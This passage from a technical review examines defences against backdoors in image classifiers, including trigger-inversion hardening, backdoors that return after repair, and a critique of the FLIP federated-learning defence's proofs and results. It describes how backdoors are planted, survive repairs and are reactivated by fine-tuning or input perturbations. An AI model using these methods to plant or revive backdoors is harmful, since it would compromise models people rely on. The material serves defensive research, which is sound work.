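That model's average class distance rose from 53 to 110, and its clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.3%. Across the five ordinary models in the main comparison, distances grew by 113% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points on average. The accuracy loss is small partly because it determines when training stops. Some classes remain close however long training lasts. Two traffic signs that differed by a single arrow were still separated by only about a 36 × 36 patch after hardening. Hardening does not protect against adversarial examples made for individual images, because class distance is based on one change that works on most of a class.

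Hardening removed most of the natural triggers that cause false alarms. A leading TrojAI scanner had wrongly flagged 32 clean models, and after hardening it flagged only 6. Hardening also removed planted backdoors, lowering the ASR from almost 100% to 1% on average across 59 TrojAI models with patch backdoors that each worked on one source class. It used 5% of the training data and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Neural Cleanse's unlearning removed 7 of the 59 backdoors and lowered the ASR of another 4 below 25%. It repairs the model once, using the smallest trigger it finds, which in these models was often a natural one, whereas hardening works through many pairs of classes and keeps searching for triggers as the model changes.

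### How exact the recovered trigger has to be

The Trojan Attack results are only weak evidence that unlearning can work with a rough copy of the trigger. It succeeded with marks that looked nothing like the attacker's, but training on clean images alone did nearly as well on those models. The two face models with BadNets backdoors are more informative. Unlearning the recovered trigger left an ASR of 6% to 7%, compared with 0% to 1.4% for the real one, so the inexact trigger removed most of the backdoor's effect and the exact one removed slightly more.

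*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an inversion method for triggers that other searches miss, reports that if the defender knows the target class, unlearning brings the ASR below 30% even if it uses random images as triggers. The paper mentions this in passing, beside a citation to earlier work on unlearning, and describes no experiment. If this holds generally, a defender could weaken a backdoor that responds to a warp or a filter without reconstructing either. However, an attacker who succeeds up to 30% of the time is still dangerous. The defender also needs to know the target class, which the outlier test often fails to identify when the trigger is not a small patch.

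Sun and colleagues themselves argue for exactness. They measured the average pixel difference between the real and recovered triggers, and then the ASR after unlearning:

| Trigger and dataset | Pixel difference | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Several patches, digits | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Square, digits | 0.005 | 0.10% |
| Square, traffic signs | 0.022 | 0.13% |
| Coloured square, faces | 0.071 | 0.22% |
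| Stripes over the whole image, digits | 0.229 | 2.17% |
| Stripes over the whole image, traffic signs | 0.290 | 2.60% |

The remaining ASR rises as the recovered trigger becomes less exact. But each row is a different attack or dataset, and both poor reconstructions are of full-image stripes, which may be harder to unlearn for other reasons. A fairer test would repair copies of the same model with triggers of varying exactness.

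Tao and colleagues came closer to such a test with 28 models that had photo filters as triggers. Ordinary hardening, which searches only for patches, brought the ASR below 3.1% in 23 of them. In the other five it reduced the ASR by 48% to 80%, which left a usable backdoor. They then replaced the mask and pattern with a change to each image's mean and standard deviation, which is closer to what a filter does. The ASR fell to nearly 0% in 27 models and to about 10% in the other.

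Patch hardening had mixed results on other unusual triggers. On four models that respond to a reflection laid over the image, it reduced the ASR from 83–99% to an average of 9%. On four models with composite triggers, which combine ordinary image features, the ASR was still 18–45% after hardening. Patch hardening can therefore weaken a backdoor that a patch cannot represent, but the filter results suggest that removing one reliably requires a search suited to the trigger. None of these triggers was learned by optimisation against a model.

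### Backdoors that return after repair

A low ASR straight after repair may mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the model has stopped responding to the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested which was true by briefly fine-tuning repaired CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images, at most ten of which had the trigger. A model that never had the backdoor should learn little from so few triggered examples, while one that retains traces of it should relearn it quickly.

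They tested four attacks: a BadNets patch, faint noise blended over the whole image, a sample-specific trigger, and an attack that keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the fine-tuning. BTI-DBF repairs the model using trigger inversion, and PAM is the remedy they propose.

| Model | Patch | Faint noise | Sample-specific | Correct labels |
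|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 99.97% |
| Repaired with PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

Before the fine-tuning, every model had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%, so the usual test could not distinguish lasting repairs from temporary ones. The backdoor also returned after four other repair methods, which prune or fine-tune the model without recovering a trigger.

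To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. When the repair had used the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the original made up more than 80% of the mix. With the other repairs, it rose above 20% well before that point. They conclude that these repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored original, so a little training can restore the backdoor.

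Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), forces the weights to move further away:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\ \ell\!\left(y,\ f_{W+\rho\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert}}(x)\right)$$

$W_0$ denotes the backdoored model's weights, $W$ the current weights and $\ell$ the training loss. At each step, PAM moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights back towards the backdoored model, works out how the weights at that point should change to give correct labels, and applies that change to the current weights. It trains on clean images and images with triggers recovered by BTI-DBF. Min and colleagues attribute BTI-DBF's failure to inexact triggers, yet PAM achieves a lasting repair with triggers from the same source. An inexact trigger can therefore suffice if the training moves the model far enough.

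PAM lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ASR after fine-tuning averaged 7.5%. Min and colleagues also used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack could not do this, although values above 0.3 gave similar results in the paper's tests.

The fine-tuning test assumes that an attacker can influence training after the repair. A malicious client in federated learning may be able to, although averaging dilutes its contribution. For attackers who cannot, Min and colleagues designed a second test that alters the input. A generator adds a faint perturbation to each triggered image so that the repaired model responds as its fine-tuned version would. Across five repair methods, this raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points. The perturbations had little effect on images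 without the trigger or on models that never had the backdoor, so they were reactivating part of the backdoor that the repair had left behind. Min and colleagues call the attack query-based, but to train the generator, the attacker must first fine-tune a copy of the repaired model. When the defender had used a different repair method from the one the generator was trained on, the ASR averaged 32%.

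*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also finds that backdoors can survive in defended models. It introduces a "backdoor existence coefficient" to measure what remains of a backdoor, and revives it by altering the input, both in image classifiers and in models that learn from several kinds of data. The attack is less effective if the defender adds noise to every input.

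### How researchers test repairs

Abad and colleagues did not record whether the backdoor returns after repair in the papers they surveyed. They did record more basic gaps in the evaluations. About 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

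Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, although a repair can lower the ASR simply by ruining the model. Abad and colleagues found examples of this when they tested 15 defences themselves. I-BAU, a fine-tuning method that Min and colleagues also tested, left CIFAR-100 models with only 39.6% clean accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove, compared with 82.4% for the defence that preserved accuracy best. On ImageNet, both I-BAU and NAD, which trains a model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images, severely reduced clean accuracy on every type of network. Abad and colleagues used the defences' default settings and acknowledge that tuning might improve the results. They used Neural Cleanse only to detect backdoors, so they did not test its unlearning on the harder datasets.

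Results from a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test with a BadNets patch ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. Narcissus's learned trigger was harder to defend against than the patch. The defences that reduced its ASR the most also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 to below 10%, and the best compromise still left an ASR of about 22% with 53% clean accuracy.

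## How FLIP combines trigger inversion with federated training

Tao and colleagues designed class-distance hardening for a single owner who has both a model and images of every class. In federated learning, the server has the model but no images, and each client may have images of only some classes. In FLIP, which several of the same researchers developed, each honest client hardens the shared model with whatever images it has, and the server combines their work by averaging.

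### One round of training

A round follows the steps of federated averaging, with some extra work on each honest client:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients it has picked, some of which may be malicious.
2. Each honest client chooses pairs of classes and searches the model for a small trigger that turns images of one class into the other. The search solves for a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse.
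3. The client stamps these triggers on its own clean images and keeps the correct labels.
4. It trains the model on the stamped and unstamped images together, and returns the new weights.
5. The server averages all the weights it receives, whoever sent them.

Suppose malicious clients are training the model to label any photograph with a certain square as "bird". An honest client searches for a mark that has this effect, puts it on photographs of cats, and trains the model to still label them "cat". Zhang and colleagues point out that if the recovered mark matched the square perfectly, the honest client's training would be the exact opposite of the attacker's.

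Honest clients search for backdoors in the global model they receive at the start of each round, so they can respond to a backdoor only in the round after it enters the model. In a continuous attack, the malicious clients strengthen the backdoor again during that same round. Honest clients harden the model every time they take part, whether or not there are signs of an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each training batch included 64 stamped images.

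### Choosing which pairs to harden

Searching for a trigger for every pair of source and target classes takes too long, since a ten-class model has 90 such pairs, a 100-class model has 9,900, and one search usually needs several hundred optimisation steps. FLIP therefore starts with a warm-up, taken from Tao and colleagues' method, that runs one search per target label. Each search looks for a universal trigger, a single mark that makes the model classify images of all the other classes as the target. The number of searches in the warm-up therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes rather than its square.

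One universal trigger gives information about every source class. As the search proceeds, the client records how far the loss falls for images of each class. Tao and colleagues define the score for source class $s$ and target class $t$ as

$$u_{s\to t}=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\ell_i^{\text{start}}-\ell_i^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss for the $i$-th image of class $s$ when the target label is $t$, and $q$ is the number of images, usually ten. The loss starts high if the model assigns $t$ a very low probability for that image, and it ends near zero once the trigger works. A large fall therefore indicates that the two classes are far apart.

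FLIP treats distant class pairs as the most promising to harden, because the distance between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, soon stops growing. The client runs separate searches only for the highest-ranked pairs.

The 2023 ICLR version of the FLIP paper puts pairs with large distances first, while the 2022 workshop version puts pairs with small distances first. The order matters because a planted backdoor makes the distance to its target label small. A client that ranked pairs by trigger size, largest first, would reach the backdoor last. Ranking by the fall in loss largely avoids this problem, because the fall depends mainly on how unlikely the target label was for the unmarked images, which a backdoor changes very little. The 2023 text describes ranking by loss, but its algorithm stores mask norms, so anyone who rebuilds FLIP from the paper has to choose between them.

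Each client keeps its scores in a table, which the paper calls a distance matrix, and reuses them the next time the server picks it. Repeating the warm-up would have used up much of the client's training time in the experiments, where it made only five passes over its data per round under a continuous attack and ten under a single-shot attack. The client updates only the entries for the pairs it hardens, so the other entries may still describe the global model from an earlier round, perhaps before an attack began. The triggers, however, always come from a search of the current model.

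A client can also start a search from a mask and pattern it found earlier. Tao and colleagues explain that a random starting point rarely changes the model's output, so the search has to find a working trigger before it can shrink it. An old trigger often still works to some extent, so the search can start shrinking it almost immediately.

### Two-way and one-way hardening

In Tao and colleagues' tests, hardening a pair of classes in both directions together increased class distances by about 30% more than hardening one direction at a time. But the two-way method requires images of both classes, and a federated client may have images of only one.

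FLIP uses the two-way method when a client has more than five images of each class. A single search then finds two masks and two patterns, and stamps each image according to its class:

$$x'=\begin{cases}(1-m_1)\odot x+m_1\odot d_1 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to class } a\\[2pt](1-m_2)\odot x+m_2\odot d_2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to class } b\end{cases}$$

The first trigger turns $a$ into $b$ and the second turns $b$ into $a$. A single loss function covers both triggers, which keeps the search from favouring either direction.

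When the client has enough images of only one class in a pair, it hardens the direction that starts from that class. The search stamps images of this source class and uses the target class only as the label the model should output, so the client needs no images of the target. It can't harden the opposite direction because it lacks the images to stamp.

Another client may be able to harden the missing direction in the same round, and averaging would then combine the two. It is uncertain whether this works as well as hardening both directions on one device, because none of Zhang and colleagues' ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of FLIP at a time) tests one-way hardening on its own.

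### A client with cats and dogs but almost no ships

A client in a CIFAR-10 system might have 300 photographs of cats, 200 of dogs and three of ships. The first time the server picks this client, the client runs the warm-up with each of the ten labels as the target.

Without a trigger, the model gives the client's cat images a probability of about 0.001 for "ship" and 0.1 for "dog". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it starts at 6.9 for "ship" and 2.3 for "dog". When the universal triggers raise both probabilities to 0.95, both losses fall to 0.05. This is a drop of nearly 7 for cat-to-ship and little more than 2 for cat-to-dog, so the client ranks cat-to-ship higher.

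The client has only three ship images, too few for two-way hardening, so it hardens in one direction. It searches for a small mark that makes the model classify its cat images as ships, stamps the mark on those images, and trains the model to keep classifying them as cats. It can do the same with its dog images. It has enough images to harden cats and dogs in both directions, but that pair ranks low because the two classes are close together.

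How much this client contributes to the defence depends on the backdoor:

- If the attacker's square turns every image into a ship, the client may well find it, or a smaller mark with the same effect, by searching from cats or dogs. It hardly matters that the client has so few ships.
- If the target is "bird", the default target class in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the client can still search from cats and dogs, although it has no birds at all.
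- If the square turns only ships into cats, the client cannot run the search it needs. The defence then depends on other clients that have enough ships.

### Refusing uncertain predictions

Honest and malicious clients train the model towards opposite answers for similar images, and averaging their updates often produces a compromise. The model becomes less confident about images with the trigger, but the attacker's label may still have the highest probability. For a cat with the attacker's square on it, the model might give 0.36 to "ship", 0.31 to "cat" and the rest to other classes, so it would still classify the image as "ship".

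FLIP's last step deals with these cases when someone uses the finished model. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the system gives no label. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and at 0.4 for CIFAR-10. The system would not label the cat in the example. They used the threshold only against continuous attacks, because single-shot attacks were easy to stop without it.

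Some ordinary images also fall below the threshold. A blurred photograph of a cat might get 0.38 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog", and the system would refuse to classify it even though "cat" was correct. The table compares the clean accuracy of hardened models under continuous attack with and without the threshold, counting a refusal as an error.

| Dataset | No threshold | With threshold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
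| MNIST | 97.2% | 96.6% | 0.6 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.8% | 73.0% | 5.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 71.3% | 4.0 points |

On Fashion-MNIST, a user who submitted 1,000 ordinary pictures would get about 58 fewer correct answers. A stricter threshold reduces accuracy more, and at 0.7, accuracy on MNIST fell to 88.9%. The benefit can be large, since on MNIST the threshold of 0.3 lowered the ASR from 22% to 2%.

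A refusal prevents the attacker from getting the target label, but the attacker can still use the trigger to stop the model from answering, which could be harmful in a road-sign reader, for example. The threshold is also difficult to choose. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by testing it on attacks they had set up themselves. A real operator has no images with the attacker's trigger, so they can measure only how often the model refuses ordinary users' images. Because the threshold is not part of the model's weights, every device that runs its own copy of the model has to apply it.

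### Server-side defences

Most defences for federated learning inspect the updates that reach the server. Some change how the server averages them, as trimmed mean does, while others, such as FLAME, group similar updates and exclude the ones that don't fit. These defences work only if malicious updates stand out, which they often don't. In a 2025 test on CIFAR-10 with a hand-chosen patch, Dao and colleagues found that only 4% of the updates FLAME flagged came from malicious clients, and that it caught only 12% of the malicious updates. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) points out that some of these defences also assume that honest clients outnumber malicious ones in every round. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which presents a client-side search similar to FLIP's, criticises most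 existing defences for assuming i.i.d. data. FLIP does not inspect updates, so it never excludes an honest client for having unusual data. However, malicious updates enter the average at full strength, and only the honest clients' training counteracts them.

### Honest clients, computing power and a converged model

FLIP works only if enough honest clients take part and carry out the extra steps. A round with no honest clients adds no hardening. The server has no way to check whether a client has run the trigger search, so a client can skip it to save battery power and return ordinary weights.

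The searches also add to each client's computing time. Dao and colleagues note that servers may impose time limits on clients, which are often phones or other small devices. In their tests, they used only models with fewer than 20 million parameters and gave each client at most 500 training examples. Zhang and colleagues evaluated FLIP's clean accuracy and ASR but not its running time, so it is unclear how many real devices could finish within such limits.

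*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by searching for the mask only once. At a set round, every client searches all the target labels and sends its best mask to the server, which averages the masks and rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. The clients train with this shared mask in later rounds. Sharing a mask could help clients that have few images, but every client has to send the server more than its weights, and a malicious client could submit a misleading mask. FLIP's clients don't share their triggers or distance matrices.

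Both defences start late in training. Yan and colleagues begin at round 100 of 200, and Zhang and colleagues wait until the global model has converged. A trigger search measures how hard it is to turn one class into another, which means little while the model is still learning to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues' released code starts from pretrained models without backdoors. The experiments therefore test whether FLIP can protect a model that was clean when the attack began, but not whether it can protect one that malicious clients have been poisoning from the first round.

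### Threat model

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker controls some clients but not the server. Malicious clients can attack in any round and by any method, as long as they follow the communication protocol. Honest clients know nothing about the trigger, and the server has no data and does not know which clients to trust.

The FLIP paper considers only "static backdoors, i.e. patch backdoors". It leaves three other kinds to future work: reflections, composite triggers, and feature-space triggers, which change each image differently. Tao and colleagues had set the same limit for class-distance hardening.

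The limit comes mainly from the search, which can represent a trigger only as a mask and a pattern. The rest of the procedure would work with another search. In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced theirs with ABS, which starts from individual neurons. ABS can also search for photo filters, but they tested it only against the same patch triggers as before.

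## What FLIP proves and what its experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues call FLIP a provable defence because they derive conditions under which hardening by honest clients weakens a backdoor. The proof covers a much simpler system than the networks in their main experiments, and it guarantees less than "provable" suggests. The experiments are better evidence that FLIP works against patch triggers.

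### The system in the proof

The proof covers one server, one honest client and one malicious client. The model is a softmax classifier with a single layer of weights $W$. It multiplies an image's pixel values by the weights to get one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

In FLIP's proof, a triggered image is $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a fixed trigger added to the image $x$. FLIP's search instead pastes triggers over the image, replacing the pixels underneath. Pasting a white pixel of brightness 255 over a pixel of brightness 100 adds 155, but over a pixel of 200 it adds only 55. A pasted patch therefore matches the proof exactly only where the background is the same in every image, as in the black corners of MNIST digits.

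The proof compares one round of training with hardening and the same round without it. The honest client takes a single gradient step, and the malicious client sends the same update in both cases, so its update cancels out. The remaining difference in the weights comes from the honest client's training on stamped images:

$$\Delta W=\eta\sum_j z_j^{T}\big(y_j-p(z_j)\big),\qquad z_j=x_j+\delta+\epsilon$$

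Here $z_j$ is a clean image with the recovered trigger added, $\epsilon$ is the error in that trigger, $y_j$ is the correct label as a vector with a single 1, $p(z_j)$ is the model's predicted probabilities and $\eta$ is the step size. The cancellation holds for only one round, because in real training the malicious client starts its next round from a model that honest clients have already hardened, and its update changes in response.

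Suppose the honest client stamps the recovered trigger on an image of a cat, and the model gives the image a probability of 0.90 for "ship", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The term $y-p$ is then −0.90 for "ship", +0.92 for "cat" and −0.02 for "dog". On another image with the trigger, this training step changes the three logits in the same proportions. The logit for "ship", the attacker's label, falls furthest because the model gave "ship" the highest probability. If the recovered trigger had activated "dog" instead, the logit for "dog" would have fallen furthest, and the one for "ship" might have barely changed.

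### Bounds on the change in loss

Theorem 1 limits how much hardening can change the loss on one image. If $c_t$ is the change in the logit of class $t$, $p_t$ is the model's probability for that class without hardening, and $y$ is the label, the loss changes by

$$\mathcal L'-\mathcal L=\log\Big(\sum_t p_t\,e^{c_t}\Big)-c_y$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the values $e^{c_t}$ and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Taking logarithms gives the theorem:

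$$\min_t c_t-c_y\ \le\ \mathcal L'-\mathcal L\ \le\ \max_t c_t-c_y$$

For a triggered image, $y$ is the attacker's target label, so a higher loss means the model has become less confident in that label.

Suppose there are three classes, the first is the target, and the logits change by −1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The lower bound is −1.2 − (−1.2) = 0 and the upper bound is 0.3 − (−1.2) = 1.5. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 before the change, the loss rises by 0.27 and the target's probability falls to 0.68. The model still chooses the target label, so the attack succeeds on this image despite the higher loss, which shows that a rise in loss does not by itself lower the ASR.

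The lower bound can never exceed zero, because $c_y$ is one of the values over which the minimum is taken. Zhang and colleagues count the defence as provably effective when the lower bounds for all triggered images sum to at least zero. No term in that sum can be positive, so every term must be zero. This means that on every triggered image, the target's logit must fall at least as far as every other logit (or rise no more than any other). The loss then rises unless all the logits change equally, but the theorem sets no minimum for the rise. The theorem can therefore rule out a fall in backdoor loss, but not guarantee the "deterministic loss elevation" that the paper claims.

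The defence can still work even if it misses the condition. For example, with logit changes of −1.2, −1.5 and 0.3 and the same starting probabilities, the lower bound is −0.3, but the loss rises by 0.12.

The same limit affects the paper's corollary about the confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many more triggered images the threshold rejects after hardening by adding the lower bound to each image's original loss and counting how many results exceed a cut-off. The lower bound is never positive, so adding it cannot increase the count, and the corollary does not guarantee any extra rejections.

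### How exact the recovered trigger must be

Theorem 2 sets a limit $\alpha$ on the error in any one pixel of the recovered trigger. If no error exceeds this limit, the summed lower bound should stay at or above zero. Zhang and colleagues write that bound as a function of the error:

$$f(\epsilon)=A-g\cdot\epsilon$$

$$A=\eta\sum_s z_s\,G\,(q_s^*-q_s),\qquad g=\eta\sum_s G\,(q_s^*-q_s),\qquad G=\sum_j z_j^{T}\big(y_j-p(z_j)\big)$$

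The index $s$ runs over the test images. The vector $q_s$ marks the target label, and $q_s^*$ marks the class whose logit falls furthest (or rises least) when image $s$ carries the true trigger. $A$ is the value when the error is zero, and $g$ measures how strongly an error in each pixel affects the bound. If every pixel is off by at most $\alpha$, the worst case lowers the bound by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g$, which gives

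$$\alpha=\frac{A}{\sum_i|g_i|}$$

For an image with only two pixels, $A=0.6$ and $g=(2,-1)$ would give a limit of 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 per pixel.

The formula is undefined in the case it is meant for. When the bound is at its maximum of zero, the target class falls furthest on every image, so $q_s^*$ always equals $q_s$. $A$ and $g$ are then both zero, and the limit is zero divided by zero. If another class falls further on even one image, the bound is negative and the condition fails. So, apart from ties, the formula gives a limit only when the actual error exceeds it.

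The derivation also treats $f$ as linear in $\epsilon$ while holding the stamped images $z$ fixed, although $z$ depends on $\epsilon$. One can repair this by fixing the recovered trigger and considering how far the true trigger might be from it, but the class that falls furthest can still change as the true trigger varies.

A defender could not check the condition in any case, because it depends on the target label, the model's response to the true trigger, and the distance between the true trigger and the recovered one. Zhang and colleagues state that each term can be computed, which is true for researchers who planted the trigger themselves. A client that knew the true trigger could stamp it on its images, so it would have no error to limit.

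Pixel-by-pixel error is also a poor measure of how well a recovered trigger works. If the search misses one pixel of a white square on a black background, the error at that pixel is as large as possible, but the model may respond just as strongly to the smaller mark. Neural Cleanse usually recovered triggers slightly smaller than the attackers' squares, and unlearning them still removed most of the backdoor.

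The second half of Theorem 2 bounds how much the loss on clean images can rise. This bound is the upper bound from Theorem 1 written out in full. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a constant but give no value for it, and it is never negative. The theorem therefore does not show that clean accuracy stays high.

### Triggers that differ between images

The proof assumes a single trigger $\delta$, and so a single error $\epsilon$. A sample-specific attack adds a different trigger $\delta_s$ to each image. If the honest client recovers one trigger $r$, the error $r-\delta_s$ varies from image to image.

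The condition could be changed to cover the largest of these errors, but then no search could make that error small. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker raises one pixel by 0.4 in one image and lowers it by 0.4 in another. A recovered trigger that leaves the pixel unchanged is off by 0.4 on both images, while one that raises it by 0.4 matches the first image but is off by 0.8 on the second. Any recovered trigger's largest error is at least half the largest difference between two of the attacker's triggers.

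The theorem gives no reason to expect FLIP to weaken such a backdoor, but FLIP might still do so in practice if the network also responds to a small fixed mark, as the four WaNet models did in Tao and colleagues' tests.

### Measured results

Zhang and colleagues tested the system from the proof on MNIST, with one honest client and one malicious client. FLIP lowered the ASR from 64.48% to 5.28% in a single-shot attack and from 63.78% to 4.90% in a continuous one. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 and 2.3 points respectively. The results show that hardening works in this simple model, but not that the theorem explains why, because the paper reports neither the trigger error nor the limit $\alpha$. An accompanying table mislabels the numbers of images that received the target label as numbers of rejected images. For example, it lists 5,816 of 9,020 triggered images without the defence and 476 with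 it, which exactly match the ASRs of 64.48% and 5.28%.

The main experiments used 100 clients with unevenly distributed data. Ten clients, four of them malicious, took part in each round. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured ASR and clean accuracy at least 60 rounds after the attack began, when its success rate was high and stable. They compared FLIP with nine server-side defences. The table shows results for the continuous attack, with ASR first and clean accuracy second. RFA replaces the average of the updates with a median-like value that outliers affect less. FLTrust gives the server 100 clean images to train on and gives more weight to client updates that resemble the server's own update.

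| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 98.71% | 99.99% / 80.35% | 84.73% / 77.83% |
| RFA | 100% / 98.54% | 100% / 85.69% | 63.10% / 79.39% |
| FLTrust | 20.60% / 91.96% | 35.36% / 74.63% | 68.70% / 74.85% |
| Krum | 0.14% / 97.59% | 20.03% / 73.18% | 18.79% / 40.29% |
| FLIP | 1.93% / 96.62% | 17.65% / 72.99% | 22.90% / 71.28% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the existing defences fail against the continuous attack, but on MNIST Krum had a lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than FLIP. On Fashion-MNIST the two were close. On CIFAR-10 Krum again had the lower ASR, but it reduced clean accuracy to 40.29%, which makes the model nearly useless. FLIP's clearest advantage is therefore on CIFAR-10, where no other defence brought the ASR below 60% while keeping the model usable. Even with FLIP, the attack there succeeded on more than one in five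 triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The paper also reports a lower ASR of 17.27% for FLIP in a separate comparison on the same dataset, without explaining the difference.

The defences differed little against the single-shot attack. FLIP reduced the ASR to 0.13% on MNIST, 3.16% on Fashion-MNIST and 7.83% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine other defences had a lower ASR, and five of those seven also kept higher clean accuracy. Single-shot attacks alone would therefore be little reason to make clients run trigger searches.

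The paper reports one figure for each condition and no spread over repeated runs, so small differences in its tables may be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, clean accuracy was 5 points higher with RFA than with no defence.

### Hardening, the threshold and trigger quality

Against the continuous attack, FLIP needs both its hardening and its confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn and measured the ASR:

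| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 99.99% | 84.73% |
| Threshold without hardening | 51.75% | 98.53% | 83.13% |
| Hardening without threshold | 22.35% | 30.67% | 52.47% |
| Both | 1.93% | 17.65% | 22.90% |

Without hardening, the model's confidence on triggered images is usually too high for the threshold to reject many of them. On MNIST, FLIP's rejection step had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. A value of 1 would mean that it separated triggered from clean images perfectly, and 0.5 that it did no better than guessing.

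Much of FLIP's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from the threshold. Without it, FLIP had an ASR of 52.47% and clean accuracy of 75.31%, compared with 63.10% and 79.39% for RFA. Zhang and colleagues used the threshold only with FLIP, arguing that most other defences cannot use one because they work by rejecting abnormal weights during training. But anyone can apply a threshold to a finished model's predictions, so a fairer comparison would have tried one with each defence.

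To test how much the recovered trigger matters, they replaced it with other marks in a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10:

| Mark used for hardening | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 80.46% | 77.52% |
| Random white shape | 81.72% | 77.89% |
| Random coloured shape | 80.99% | 78.65% |
| Trigger recovered by FLIP | 7.83% | 73.41% |
| Attacker's real trigger | 2.64% | 76.98% |

Random marks had no effect, so training on images with something pasted over them is not enough to produce the benefit. This result is in tension with Sun and colleagues' passing remark that unlearning random images can bring the ASR below 30%, although their defender knows the target class and repairs a finished model. Hardening with the real trigger lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, compared with 4 points for FLIP. Most of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from training against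 marks that the attacker was not using.

The choice of search method mattered less. Zhang and colleagues replaced FLIP's search with ABS and had each honest client recover the ten most likely triggers. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was almost the same as with FLIP's own search, at 8.00% in the single-shot attack and 22.38% in the continuous attack. Clean accuracy in the continuous attack was 3.6 percentage points higher, at 74.90%.

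The FLIP experiments also tested triggers two, four, six and eight times the original size in a single-shot attack on MNIST. FLIP kept the ASR below 1% at every size. Without a defence, the smallest trigger reached an ASR of only 1.48%, so it was not a real test, but the larger ones reached 94% to 98%. This is an easy setting, since eight of the nine other defences kept the ASR of the standard single-shot attack on MNIST below 0.5%. The results do not show how large a trigger FLIP could handle in a continuous attack or on photographs.

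Uneven data did not weaken FLIP in the one setting where Zhang and colleagues varied the unevenness, again a single-shot attack on MNIST. With FLIP, the ASR was 0.34% with the most uneven data and 1.96% with the most even. Without a defence, the corresponding rates were 75.97% and 93.25%, so the attack itself was stronger when the data were more even.

### An attacker who knows about FLIP

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The malicious clients ran the same trigger search as the honest ones, then trained the backdoor on their own images stamped with the recovered triggers. In a continuous attack, the ASR was 0.61% on MNIST, 18.94% on Fashion-MNIST and 14.02% on CIFAR-10. It was lower than for the ordinary attack on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack reduced clean accuracy to 60.08%, compared with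 71.28% under the ordinary attack.

This test gives little evidence about attackers who avoid patches. FLIP's honest clients can only search for triggers made of a mask and a pattern, and the malicious clients used triggers of that kind. An attacker who understood the method would have more reason to use a warp or a filter.

### Tests by other researchers

Yan and colleagues reran FLIP to compare it with their own defence, FedBAP. They used a hand-chosen 5 × 5-pixel patch and 100 clients, ten of them malicious. They drew ten clients at random each round, so on average one was malicious, compared with four in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the ASR over the last 20 of 200 rounds.

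| Dataset and network | Data | No defence, average | FLIP, average | FLIP, highest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | uneven | 97.88% | 4.37% | 15.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | even | 99.11% | 10.33% | 94.80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | uneven | 60.16% | 2.48% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | even | 83.86% | 2.82% | 7.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | uneven | 98.50% | 5.92% | 82.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | even | 98.20% | 5.27% | 93.81% |

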